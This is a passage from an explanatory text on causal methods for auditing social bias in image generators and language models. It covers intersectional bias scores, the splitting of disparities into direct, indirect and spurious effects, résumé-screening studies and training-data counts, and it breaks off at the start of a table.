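Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Connect*, measured these side effects for eight attributes: gender, age, ethnicity, body type, disability, clothing, emotion and environment (indoors or outdoors). They used 26 occupations and five image generators: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5, Flux-dev, Playground 2.5 and Kandinsky 2.2. Each altered prompt added a single attribute to the original, for example changing "a photo of a nurse" to "a photo of an old nurse". Each occupation had 26 altered prompts, and each prompt produced 48 pictures. MiniGPT-v2 was again the detector, this time answering a multiple-choice question about each attribute.

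To test whether ethnicity affects gender, BiasConnect makes a table with a row for each ethnicity in the prompt and a column for each gender in the pictures. A chi-square test checks whether the rows differ by more than chance would explain. If the p-value is below 0.0001, BiasConnect draws an arrow from ethnicity to gender.

The Intersectional Sensitivity score then estimates whether balancing the first attribute would help or harm the second:

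IS = W(original pictures, target) − W(balanced pictures, target)

The balanced set combines equal numbers of pictures from each altered prompt. The target is the distribution the auditor considers ideal, which in most of the study was an equal share for every category. W is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. For two categories one unit apart, it is the share of pictures that would have to change category. A positive score means that balancing the first attribute brings the second closer to the target, and a negative score means that balancing the first moves the second further away.

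The following invented counts show how balancing ethnicity can make gender less balanced in pictures of athletes.

| Ethnicity in the prompt | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24 | 24 |
| African American | 30 | 18 |
| Asian | 26 | 22 |
| South Asian | 46 | 2 |
| Middle Eastern | 44 | 4 |
| Hispanic | 34 | 14 |
| All six together | 204 | 84 |
| None (original prompt) | 28 | 20 |

The chi-square statistic for the six ethnicities is 42.8, well above the 25.7 needed to add an arrow to the causal graph. The original pictures are 58.3% men, a distance of 0.083 from an equal split. The set with ethnicity balanced is 70.8% men, a distance of 0.208. The score is 0.083 − 0.208 = −0.125, so balancing ethnicity would increase the surplus of men. The study found the same pattern in actual generated pictures of athletes, with a score of −0.198, because the generator drew most South Asian athletes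 as men.

The arrow and the score can conflict because they use different comparisons. If all six ethnicities gave 70% men, there would be no arrow, but the score would still be negative because the original prompt gave fewer men. If balancing changed a set from 60% men to 60% women, the score would be zero despite the large shift.

To check the scores, Shukla and colleagues repaired one attribute at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ITI-GEN, a method that learns additions to the prompt from example pictures. In 29.4% of the pairs they examined, repairing one attribute made another less balanced. That figure counts any decline, however small, and some declines would happen by chance with 48 pictures. The predicted and actual effects had an average correlation of 0.696. Among the listed occupations, the correlation ranged from 0.399 for pharmacists to 0.997 for nurses, though the nurse figure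 is based on only five arrows.

The graphs are less stable than Shukla and colleagues suggest. Removing 8 of the 48 pictures changed an average of 2.4 arrows, which they describe as a low impact. But the graphs for the seven occupations they list have only 5 to 14 arrows each, so 2.4 could be a substantial share.

More fundamentally, pairwise tests can't separate direct effects from indirect ones. If naming a gender changes a librarian's clothes, and the clothes change the librarian's expression, BiasConnect can draw an arrow from gender to emotion even when there is no direct effect. An auditor could check for this by adding "in formal attire" to both the male and the female prompt, which would hold clothing fixed the way the salary example held employment fixed.

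### Deciding what to repair first

*Mitigate One, Skew Another* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, dropped the arrows and kept the full table of scores. It also rescaled the distance to run from 0 to 1, so the athlete score of −0.198 became −0.40.

With their repair algorithm, InterMit, the user sets a weight for how much each attribute matters. InterMit repairs the attribute with the best weighted total of effects, generates the pictures again, and repeats until the weighted bias falls below a threshold. Suppose clothing and emotion each have a weight of 0.5. If repairing clothing improves clothing by 0.4 and emotion by 0.3, its total is 0.35. If repairing emotion improves emotion by 0.5 and doesn't change clothing, its total is 0.25, so InterMit repairs clothing first.

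On Stable Diffusion 1.4, InterMit left an average bias of 0.33 after 2.38 repairs, compared with 0.52 after 3.15 repairs for ITI-GEN. This comparison doesn't show how much the ordering helped, because InterMit made its repairs by rewriting the prompt, while ITI-GEN used its own method and had to handle more attributes than it was designed for.

The choice of target can also reverse the advice. When the researchers changed the target from equal shares to the distribution in 48 real photographs of programmers, most of whom dressed informally, the score for balancing clothing in Kandinsky's pictures fell from +0.88 to −0.79.

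*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) uses the scores to build a directed graph, called BiasGraph, to find biases that lie upstream of others. However, pairwise tests can produce arrows in both directions between two attributes, in which case neither is upstream of the other.

### An assistant in a pink hat

Changing one attribute at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of attributes. Testing every combination of BiasConnect's categories would take 6,912 prompts per occupation, or more than 330,000 pictures at 48 per prompt.

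*How Bias Binds*, by Li, Chang and Chen, examines gender bias in prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". In the text encoder they studied, "pink" was closely associated with women and "hat" with men, so the effect of the whole phrase is hard to predict from its parts. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate images of people in various occupations, with and without an added object, and measured the gender imbalance on a scale where 0 means an equal split. They also tested existing debiasing methods, including DGDebias, which steers the model toward a chosen gender mix during image generation.

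| Occupation | No repair, plain prompt | No repair, object added | DGDebias, plain prompt | DGDebias, object added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| CEO | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Mechanic | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Nurse | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Secretary | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Average, all occupations | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Without a repair, adding objects to the prompt increased the imbalance for assistants and secretaries but reduced it for mechanics and nurses, and the average didn't change. The result for CEOs is more worrying, because an auditor who tested DGDebias only on the plain prompt would conclude that it had almost removed the imbalance, when much of it returns once the CEO is wearing or carrying something. These figures pool objects with and without a color, so they don't show whether "pink" and "hat" have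 a larger effect together than separately.

Nobody can test every combination, so some researchers search for the worst ones. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses a language model to write readable prompts that maximize an image generator's bias, and reports that subtle changes in wording can greatly amplify it. This kind of search finds prompts that trigger strong bias, but it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use.

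### Graphs proposed by language models

A language model can propose a causal graph from the names of the variables alone. Verma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, using two standard networks whose true arrows are known. The models found nearly all the true arrows (recall of 0.9 to 1.0) but added many false ones (precision of 0.23 to 0.69). At the lowest precision, 77% of the proposed arrows were false.

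The problem arises partly because the researchers asked about two or three variables at a time, so the models' answers could leave out the effects of the others. Extra arrows in the right direction are often tolerable, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. A reversed arrow is more serious, since it can turn a background variable into a mediator. Verma and colleagues propose using the kind of graph FCI produces, in which a circle can mark an uncertain direction.

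Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, go further and argue that language models should never be used to decide whether a causal link exists or which way it runs. They would let a model guide where an algorithm searches, as long as the algorithm uses the data to choose the best graph. The better reason for caution comes from their experiments, in which the models' answers changed with word order and irrelevant detail, and some methods looked better than they were because the prompts contained the correct answer. They also argue that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph relates each variable only to its direct causes. This argument is not convincing by itself, because a model can still learn that some earlier words make no difference.

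Newer models do much better on a narrower task. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) uses a language model to propose a graph that fits the standard fairness model. Given the protected attribute and an unordered list of other variables, the language model has to pick out the background variables and put the rest in causal order. The template then supplies all the arrows. The paper tests five language models on twelve graphs, listing the variables in five different orders for each graph.

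| Model | Role score (%) | Pairs in the right order (%) | Whole graph correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.1 | 95.8 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 94.5 | 87.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.1 | 56.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3-8B | 73.2 | 45.8 | 11.7 |

The role score measures how well a model separated background variables from the rest. An answer counts as correct if it matches a graph that the researchers wrote or reviewed. Ten of the twelve graphs were hypothetical examples that the researchers drafted with help from a language model, which may have made the graphs easier for language models to reproduce. The fixed template also prevents many of the errors that Verma and colleagues found.

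All nine of GPT-6 Astra's mismatches came from two graphs with ambiguous variables. In one graph, the model put type of employer before weekly working hours, while the reference graph had the opposite order. The order is ambiguous because people may choose an employer that offers the hours they want, or the employer may set the hours.

The other graph describes a moderation system that removes online messages, with the author's language as the protected attribute. In the reference graph, language affects a message's content. In three of five answers, GPT-6 Astra instead treated content as a background variable, which makes sense if "content" means the topic the author had in mind before writing. A gap in removals that runs through content is an indirect effect of language in the reference graph but a spurious effect in GPT-6 Astra's version, so a repair that relied on GPT-6 Astra's version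 and targeted only indirect effects would leave the gap in place. Okanović and colleagues therefore recommend that a user or expert review the proposed roles and order before anyone relies on the graph.

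## Splitting a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts

An auditor who has settled on a causal graph can calculate how much of a disparity follows each kind of path. Suppose a story-writing model combines the three mechanisms from the salary example. The person described is older in 80% of prompts about men and 40% of prompts about women, and the model gives full-time jobs to 80% of the men and 40% of the women. The chance of a high salary is 10%, plus 10 percentage points for a man, 30 for a full-time worker and 20 for an older person. As a result, 60% of men get a high salary, compared with 30% of women.

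To divide the 30-point gap, the auditor starts with the stories about women and changes one thing at a time.

| Stories | High salary | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Women, as written | 30% | |
| The same characters as men, with the jobs they had as women | 40% | +10 (direct) |
| The same characters as men, with the jobs they would get as men | 52% | +12 (indirect) |
| The actual men, who are older | 60% | +8 (spurious) |

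### The formulas

Let x₀ stand for women and x₁ for men. W_x₀ means the values the mediators would have if X were x₀, so Y_{x₁, W_x₀} is the outcome for somebody who is a man in every respect except the job, which is the one he would have had as a woman. Plečko and Bareinboim use these definitions:

- total variation: TV = E[Y | x₁] − E[Y | x₀]
- direct effect: DE = E[Y_{x₁, W_x₀} | x₀] − E[Y_x₀ | x₀]
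- indirect effect: IE = E[Y_{x₁, W_x₀} | x₀] − E[Y_x₁ | x₀]
- spurious effect: SE = E[Y_x₁ | x₀] − E[Y_x₁ | x₁]

The three effects combine as TV = DE − IE − SE. IE and SE are subtracted because they measure the reverse change, from x₁ to x₀. In the table, DE is 10, IE is 40 − 52 = −12 and SE is 52 − 60 = −8, so TV = 10 − (−12) − (−8) = 30. When Plečko reports results, he reverses the signs of IE and SE so that the three numbers add up to TV. The rest of this section does the same, so a positive number always means a higher outcome for x₁.

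These effects are called x-specific because the direct and indirect parts are averages over one group, here the women. Natural effects are averages over everybody:

- natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y_{x₁, W_x₀}] − E[Y_x₀]
- natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y_x₁] − E[Y_{x₁, W_x₀}]

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect of changing X, which excludes the spurious part. Researchers also use these effects to study mediators inside a neural network.

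Averaging over everybody can hide discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical startup that favors men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half the applicants are older, so the natural direct effect averages out to zero. But the women tend to be younger, so the direct effect among them is 3.6 points in favor of men.

The split can also depend on the order of the changes. Suppose that being a man raises the chance of a high salary by 20 points, but only for full-time workers, and that age doesn't matter. Women then get a high salary 22% of the time and men 50%. Changing the sex first and the job second gives a direct effect of 8 points and an indirect effect of 20. Changing the job first gives a direct effect of 16 points and an indirect effect of 12. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026)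 lists both as valid ways to divide the same total effect, so auditors should state which one they used.

### When the data can answer the question

Nobody can observe a man with the job he would have had as a woman, so the auditor has to estimate that average from other data. Under the standard fairness model, the formula is

E[Y_{x, W_x′} | X = x″] = Σ over z and w of E[Y | x, z, w] × P(w | x′, z) × P(z | x″)

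The three values x, x′ and x″ can differ. To get the 40% in the table, the auditor sets x to "man" and both x′ and x″ to "woman". They take the women's ages, give each age the jobs that women of that age get, and then look up the salaries of men with those ages and jobs.

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four assumptions behind natural effects. Under three of them, the recorded background variables account for all confounding between the attribute and the outcome, between the attribute and the mediators, and between the mediators and the outcome. The fourth is cross-world independence. In the salary example, this means that among people with the same background, the job somebody would have as a woman gives no information about the salary that person would earn as a man in any particular job.

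This last assumption is the most disputed because it concerns two worlds that can't both happen. According to *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020), nobody can verify it even in principle without relying on other assumptions that are just as problematic. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that redefining the effects makes the assumption unnecessary without changing the formulas. Under the new definitions, the auditor uses a job drawn at random from those of women with the same background, instead of the job this person would have had as a woman.

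The revised definition suits generative models well because an auditor can apply it in an experiment. The model first generates jobs for women, then the auditor puts those jobs into prompts about men of the same ages and records the salaries the model generates.

### A switch for each mechanism

A generative model can invent a person's job, age and race as well as the outcome, so Plečko adds a switch to each of three mechanisms: one that produces the protected attribute and background variables, one for the mediators, and one for the outcome. Each switch selects either the real-world mechanism or the model's. Changing the switches one at a time gives four datasets.

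| Dataset | Attribute and background (X, Z) | Mediators (W) | Outcome (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survey | Survey | Survey |
| 2 | Survey | Survey | Model |
| 3 | Survey | Model | Model |
| 4 | Model | Model | Model |

Comparing datasets 1 and 4 shows how the model's disparity differs from the real one. With the signs reversed as above, the change in disparity is the sum of the changes in the three effects:

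TV₄ − TV₁ = (DE₄ − DE₁) + (IE₄ − IE₁) + (SE₄ − SE₁)

Each of these changes then splits into three steps. For the direct effect,

DE₄ − DE₁ = (DE₂ − DE₁) + (DE₃ − DE₂) + (DE₄ − DE₃)

One step replaces the outcome, another the mediators, and the third the attribute and background. For a conventional screener, only the outcome step can be nonzero, because the screener takes everything else from real records.

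Plečko replaces the outcome first because a model can fill in the rest when a prompt supplies real facts. The reverse order would combine model-generated people with real-world outcomes, which would require a separate statistical model of how those outcomes arise. The order may affect the results, as it did in the example with full-time men. Okanović and colleagues extend the split to several generated attributes, treating each as a possible mediator for those after it, so that a user can choose which effects to remove.

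### From a survey record to a row of data

To build dataset 3 for a study of marijuana use, Plečko's program does the following:

1. It takes a survey record, such as a White woman aged 30 to 34.
2. It writes a prompt that gives her age, sex and race as known facts. Education, income and monthly marijuana use appear as unknown facts, with a list of possible values for each. The prompt also states that the population is adults in the United States in 2023.
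3. The model under study writes a story of fewer than 200 words that mentions every fact. In one example, the woman has a bachelor's degree, earns $50,000 to $74,999 and has used marijuana within the last month.
4. A second language model, the annotator, reads the story and answers a multiple-choice question about each unknown fact. The program takes the answer with the highest probability, so the annotator adds no random variation.

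For dataset 2, education and income move to the list of known facts. For dataset 4, the model has to supply every fact.

Plečko then estimates the effects with doubly robust estimation, which combines a prediction of the outcome with a prediction of group membership. With enough data, the estimate is right if either prediction is right.

### Ten models and three surveys

The study covered ten open-weight models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.3 70B, and used 8,192 records from each of three US surveys from 2023:

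- The National Survey on Drug Use and Health compares monthly marijuana use among White people and minorities (Black or Hispanic people). The background variables are age and sex, and the mediators are education and income.
- The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System compares diabetes in the same groups. It adds body mass index and exercise to the mediators.
- The American Community Survey compares how often employed men and women earn less than $50,000. The background variables are age, race and region, and the mediators are education, hours worked and type of employer.

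The table shows the real effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A positive number means the outcome is more common among minorities or women.

| Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Diabetes | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Low earnings | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 | 11.2 |

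Plečko compared each model's effects with these. A model amplifies an effect by making it larger in the same direction, dampens it by making it smaller, and reverses it by changing its sign. Three surveys, three effects and three datasets with generated values give 27 comparisons per model.

| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 15% | 56% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30% | 59% | 11% |
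| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 44% | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 41% | 44% |

On average, the ten models amplified about 33% of the effects, dampened 47% and reversed 20%. Plečko says these percentages cover only effects that disadvantage the protected group, but they match counts out of 27, so they seem to include all 27 effects.

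The labels exaggerate how much is known about each model. Three of the nine real effects are too close to zero to be statistically significant, including the indirect effects for marijuana use and low earnings. If the real effect is 0.2 points, a model with an effect of 0.5 is labeled as amplifying it and one with −0.1 as reversing it, though both differences may be due to chance. The sizes of the effects and their intervals are more informative.

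The study also found no evidence that models from the same family have similar biases. The closest pair was Llama 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, which come from different developers, while the two Gemma models were much further apart. With so few families, the test could have missed a real similarity, but an auditor shouldn't assume that results for one model apply to a larger model in the same family.

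### Gemma and marijuana

For marijuana use, the real direct effect is −3.8 points, meaning minorities use marijuana less than White people of the same age, sex, education and income. The table shows the results as Gemma 3 27B replaced more of the real mechanisms.

| Supplied by Gemma | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 | −1.8 |
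| Marijuana use | −1.8 ± 2.7 | −1.1 ± 1.2 | about 3.7 | about 0.8 |
| Marijuana use, education and income | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | 6.7 ± 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Everything | −1.0 ± 8.3 | 1.0 ± 4.9 | 5.8 ± 8.9 | 5.8 |

In the third row, minority characters use marijuana 10.6 points more often than White ones, but in reality minorities use it 1.8 points less often. The two disparities differ by 12.4 points, of which 8.1 are direct, 4.9 spurious and −0.6 indirect.

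Training Gemma to ignore race would remove the direct 4.3 points but leave the spurious 6.7. An auditor who saw only the 10.6 points might miss this and conclude that Gemma simply links marijuana to race. Minorities in the survey are younger on average, and in the third row the characters' ages still come from the survey. Gemma's stories therefore exaggerate the role of age or sex, either directly or through education and income. Correcting this requires changing how Gemma writes about young people of every race.

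The evidence that Gemma's direct effect is higher than the real one is stronger than the evidence that it is above zero. Gemma's effect is 8.1 points higher than the real one, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Gemma's effect is 4.3 points, with a margin of error of 2.9. Because it is one of 270 model effects in the study, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would make it non-significant.

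It is less clear why the direct effect rose by 6.1 points when Gemma also supplied education and income. Plečko's explanation is that the influence of race on marijuana use in Gemma's stories depends on the character's education and income, and that the mix of education and income levels in the stories differs from the survey's. Another possible cause is the change of prompt. The method assumes that Gemma assigns marijuana use in the same way whether the prompt states the character's income or Gemma generates it, which may not be true. An auditor could test this assumption by stating the incomes Gemma generated as known facts in new prompts and checking whether marijuana use stays the same.

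### Qwen and diabetes

With Qwen 3.5 27B, the largest reversal appears only when the model invents the people as well. In reality, diabetes is 3.2 percentage points more common among minorities. The direct and indirect effects add up to 8.4 points, but minorities' younger ages offset 5.2 points.

When Qwen supplied only the diagnosis for real survey records, the direct effect fell from 5.7 points to 0.2. The indirect effect hardly changed, at 3.2 points, and the spurious effect shrank to −1.8, so the total was 1.6 points. An auditor who stopped there would conclude that Qwen mostly understates the disparity.

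The indirect effect then fell to −0.1 points when Qwen also generated education, income, body mass index and exercise, and to −6.3 when it generated race, age and sex too. In these fully generated stories, the direct effect was −1.8 points and the spurious effect −1.6, for a total of −9.7, so diabetes was now much more common among the White characters.

The relevant result depends on how people use the model. A clinic that asks Qwen about real patients should look at dataset 2, where the missing direct effect could lead Qwen to underestimate the risk for minority patients. A company that uses Qwen to invent patients for training doctors should look at dataset 4.

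### Qualifications against names and addresses

An indirect effect can combine paths that the law treats differently. Yu and colleagues therefore used their PopResume résumés to measure the path through qualifications (education and experience) separately from the path through name and address.

The 60,800 résumés cover nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction laborers. Fixed rules turned each applicant's profile into a résumé, so differences in writing style could not affect the scores.

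Four language models scored the résumés as text, from 0 to 100. Four vision-language models, which can read images, scored pictures of the résumés with and without a synthetic photo of the applicant. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was in both groups. Combining five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models per format gave 120 cases.

The effects of the two paths can depend on which one the auditor changes first. Suppose the auditor sets male applicants' qualifications to those typical of women or men, does the same with their names and addresses, and the screener gives these average scores.

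| | Women's names and addresses | Men's names and addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Women's qualifications | 60 | 61 |
| Men's qualifications | 64 | 67 |

Changing the qualifications adds 4 points if the auditor does it first and 6 if second. Changing the names and addresses adds 1 point if done first and 3 if second. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, which gives 5 points for qualifications and 2 for names and addresses. The averages always add up to the whole indirect effect, which here is 67 − 60 = 7 points.

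They then identified five patterns, counting an effect as present if its 95% interval excluded zero. In the examples below, a positive number means an advantage for men or White applicants.

| Pattern | Cases | Example | Total | Direct | Qualifications | Name and address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, though the résumé states neither sex nor race | 49 of 80 | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, accountants, sex | 1.08 | 5.25 | 2.03 | −6.21 |
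| Direct and indirect effects cancel | 6 of 120 | GPT-4o-mini, software developers, sex | −0.03 | −0.88 | 1.63 | −0.78 |
| Qualifications only | 6 of 120 | Llama-3.1-8B, teachers, sex | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Name and address only | 6 of 120 | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, software developers, race | −0.77 | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.75 |
| Both indirect paths | 53 of 120 | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, software developers, sex | 0.66 | 0.47 | 2.71 | −2.53 |

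The patterns overlap, and GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers fit three of them. The total effect of sex on these scores was almost zero, so comparing men's and women's overall scores would have shown almost no difference. But men gained 1.63 points through their qualifications and lost about the same amount through the other two paths combined.

The 49 direct effects are far more than the four or so expected by chance, but they are hard to interpret. These résumés indicate an applicant's sex only through the first name, including where it appears in the email address. Any effect of sex should therefore run through the name, and the direct effect should be zero. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer sex from the name or education and then use it, but in their graph that inference is part of the indirect path.

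The way they grouped the names may explain why the direct effect for accountants is so large and the effect of name and address is almost equally large in the opposite direction. To make the estimates more stable, they sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral groups, and into a few age groups, instead of using each name separately. Within the neutral group, men and women still tend to have different names, and a screener's reaction to that difference would count as a direct effect. Few women have male-typical names, so the estimates for such combinations of gender and name rest on few résumés. The total effect doesn't use the grouped names, so it is more reliable than the split.

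The results with photos are easier to interpret because a photo adds information about sex and race that isn't among the measured mediators. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. In the most striking case, the direct effect in favor of men in InternVL2-8B's scores for construction laborers rose from 0.14 points to 7.36. The photos also varied in hairstyle and glasses, which may have contributed to some of the changes.

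Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their method recovers a known bias. They propose building screeners with a bias deliberately added along one path and checking whether it shows up in the estimate for that path.

### What a wrong graph does to the numbers

The parts of a disparity add up to the total even if the graph is wrong. The table shows how the 30-point salary gap divides if the auditor puts a variable in the wrong place in the graph or doesn't record it.

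| Auditor's treatment of the variables | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Treats employment as background | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Doesn't record employment | 22 | 0 | 8 |
| Doesn't record age | 18 | 12 | 0 |

In practice, "direct" means everything that doesn't pass through the variables the auditor measured. For example, the mediators in Plečko's earnings results don't include occupation. If women earn less partly because they work in different occupations, that part of the gap can count toward the direct effect of 10.4 points, even though many people would call it indirect.

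*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) cites research in which minor changes to the assumed graph led to significant disagreements about fairness. Reusing a graph from another audit is also risky. *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (2023) learned six graphs, one for each combination of three datasets and two protected attributes. The graphs had 138 connections on average, but only 14 appeared in all six. Some of that variation is expected because different datasets can have different causes. An auditor can at least repeat the calculation under each plausible graph and report which parts change.

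### Errors by the annotator

Plečko's annotator was Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the ten models under study. A person checked its annotations on 140 story-variable pairs. In 4.9% of the pairs, the story didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. In the rest, the annotator agreed with the person 96.4% of the time.

If the annotator makes mistakes equally often in both directions and for both groups, a 3.6% error rate shrinks a gap in a yes-or-no outcome by only about 7%. Mistakes that depend on race could distort the gap much more. Suppose 4.9% of stories are unclear about marijuana use, and the annotator answers "yes" for every minority character in these stories and "no" for every White one. That alone would create a gap of 4.9 points, larger than Gemma's direct effect of 4.3. Nothing suggests that the annotator was this biased, but 14 checks per model were too few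 to rule out a smaller bias of the same kind. A simple safeguard is to remove the character's race from the story before the annotator reads it.

If the annotator often misreads a mediator such as education, adjusting for it removes only some of its influence, and the rest can be counted as a direct effect.

### Causes that nobody recorded

The formulas also fail if an unrecorded variable confounds the relationships in the graph. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, consider hidden causes that link the protected attribute to the outcome, the mediators or the background variables. With such causes present, the data no longer determine the direct, indirect and spurious effects. In the paper's example, a program predicts prison sentences from a defendant's race, offense and criminal history, but the data may lack the defendant's housing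 situation and family background, which could bias the estimated effect of race.

They report a range instead of a single number. The auditor chooses a sensitivity parameter, Γ, which limits how strong the hidden confounding can be. A value of 1 means there is none, and larger values allow more, which widens the range. An auditor unsure what value to use can increase Γ until the range for the direct effect includes zero, then consider whether confounding that strong is plausible. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, had developed a similar analysis for counterfactual fairness, but it allowed hidden causes only between the covariates and assumed a particular form for the equations.

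For a generative model, the risk depends on which dataset the auditor uses. In dataset 2, the prompt states the person's race, background and mediators, and the model has no other information about that person, so a hidden fact about the real person, such as family wealth, can't affect its answer. Such a fact can still bias the estimates of real-world effects from dataset 1, and any comparison between the model and reality that uses them.

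In dataset 3, the model can introduce a hidden cause. If it makes the character a musician early in a story, that may affect both the income and the marijuana use it writes next. Occupation isn't among the recorded variables, so the split between direct and indirect effects could be wrong. The combined effect of race would still be right, because the prompt sets race, age and sex before the model writes anything. An auditor could reduce the problem by having the annotator record occupation too, or by writing the same occupation into every prompt.

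## Reading the training data without mistaking correlation for cause

If a model makes most of its mechanics men, its training data is an obvious place to look for the reason. When developers publish that data, anyone can count how often each occupation appears with men and with women, then compare the counts with the model's output. This costs far less than retraining a model, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose 80% of the gendered pronouns in a corpus's sentences about nurses are "she", and the model makes 80% of its nurses women. The model may have learned this from those sentences, but it may also have learned it from sentences about hospitals, or during post-training and matched the corpus figure by chance.

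### What the counts can predict

The largest count of this kind covers LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find the people in the pictures and label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million of them. For each of more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor", they took the pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They then used two early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each word.

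A straight line through the data predicted 63% to 64% of the variation between words in the generated pictures. Allowing the line to curve added only one to three points in similar tests. The counts therefore predict the generated pictures fairly well, but we can't tell from this percentage whether a model exaggerates the imbalances in its training data. If women made up 20%, 50% and 80% of the training pictures for three jobs and 5%, 50% and 95% of the generated ones, the line would still fit perfectly. The counts also don't come from Stable Diffusion's own training data, which was drawn from a larger collection, LAION-5B, that the researchers expect to be similar.

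Counting single words works less well for text. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested 28 language models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun and had no other strongly gendered words, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They counted a model as preferring one version if it gave that version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The models showed no preference in only 9% to 41% of the pairs, and 22 of the 28 preferred "he" in the example above.

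Belem and colleagues conclude that gendered words can't be the only source of the bias. But their score for how gendered a word w is, taken from counts in a public corpus called the Pile, works out as

δ(w) = log [p(w, she) / p(w, he)] − log [p(she) / p(he)]

where p(w, she) is the probability of finding w near "she". The last term subtracts the overall balance of pronouns. If "he" were twice as common as "she" in the corpus, a word with a score of zero would also appear twice as often with "he", and a model that copied the corpus exactly would prefer "he" by more than the 1.65 limit. This could explain some of the preferences for "he", though not the cases in which models preferred "she".

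### The bias amplification paradox

A model that learns to fit its training data should reproduce its imbalances, so it is puzzling when the model makes them worse. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated an apparent case of this in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training images whose captions mention it and generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then used a classifier to label the apparent gender of the people in both sets of images.

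Let T be the percentage of women in the training pictures for an occupation and G the percentage in the generated pictures. The amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

which is positive when the generated pictures are further from an equal split. For mechanics, women appeared in 17.6% of the training pictures but only 1.6% of those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew for the "face" prompt, so A = 48.4 − 32.4 = 16.0 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

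However, the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did, through a gendered word, a pronoun or a name. Caption writers were also more likely to mention gender when it was unusual for the job, doing so for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Dropping every caption that states gender would therefore lower the share of women among mechanics from 17.6% to about 9%, and the amplification from 16.0 points to about 7.

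Whether the gender is stated is a collider, because it depends on both the worker's gender and the occupation. Selecting cases by a collider is usually a mistake, but here it makes the comparison fairer because the test prompts also leave gender out.

Seshadri and colleagues made this correction for all the occupations. They also tried a second correction, replacing the random sample with the 500 captions whose wording was closest to the prompt. A random caption containing "president" might be about the head of a local business association, whereas the model generated images of national leaders for "a photo of the face of a president". The closest captions were also mostly about national leaders. The table shows the average amplification in percentage points.

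| Training captions used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
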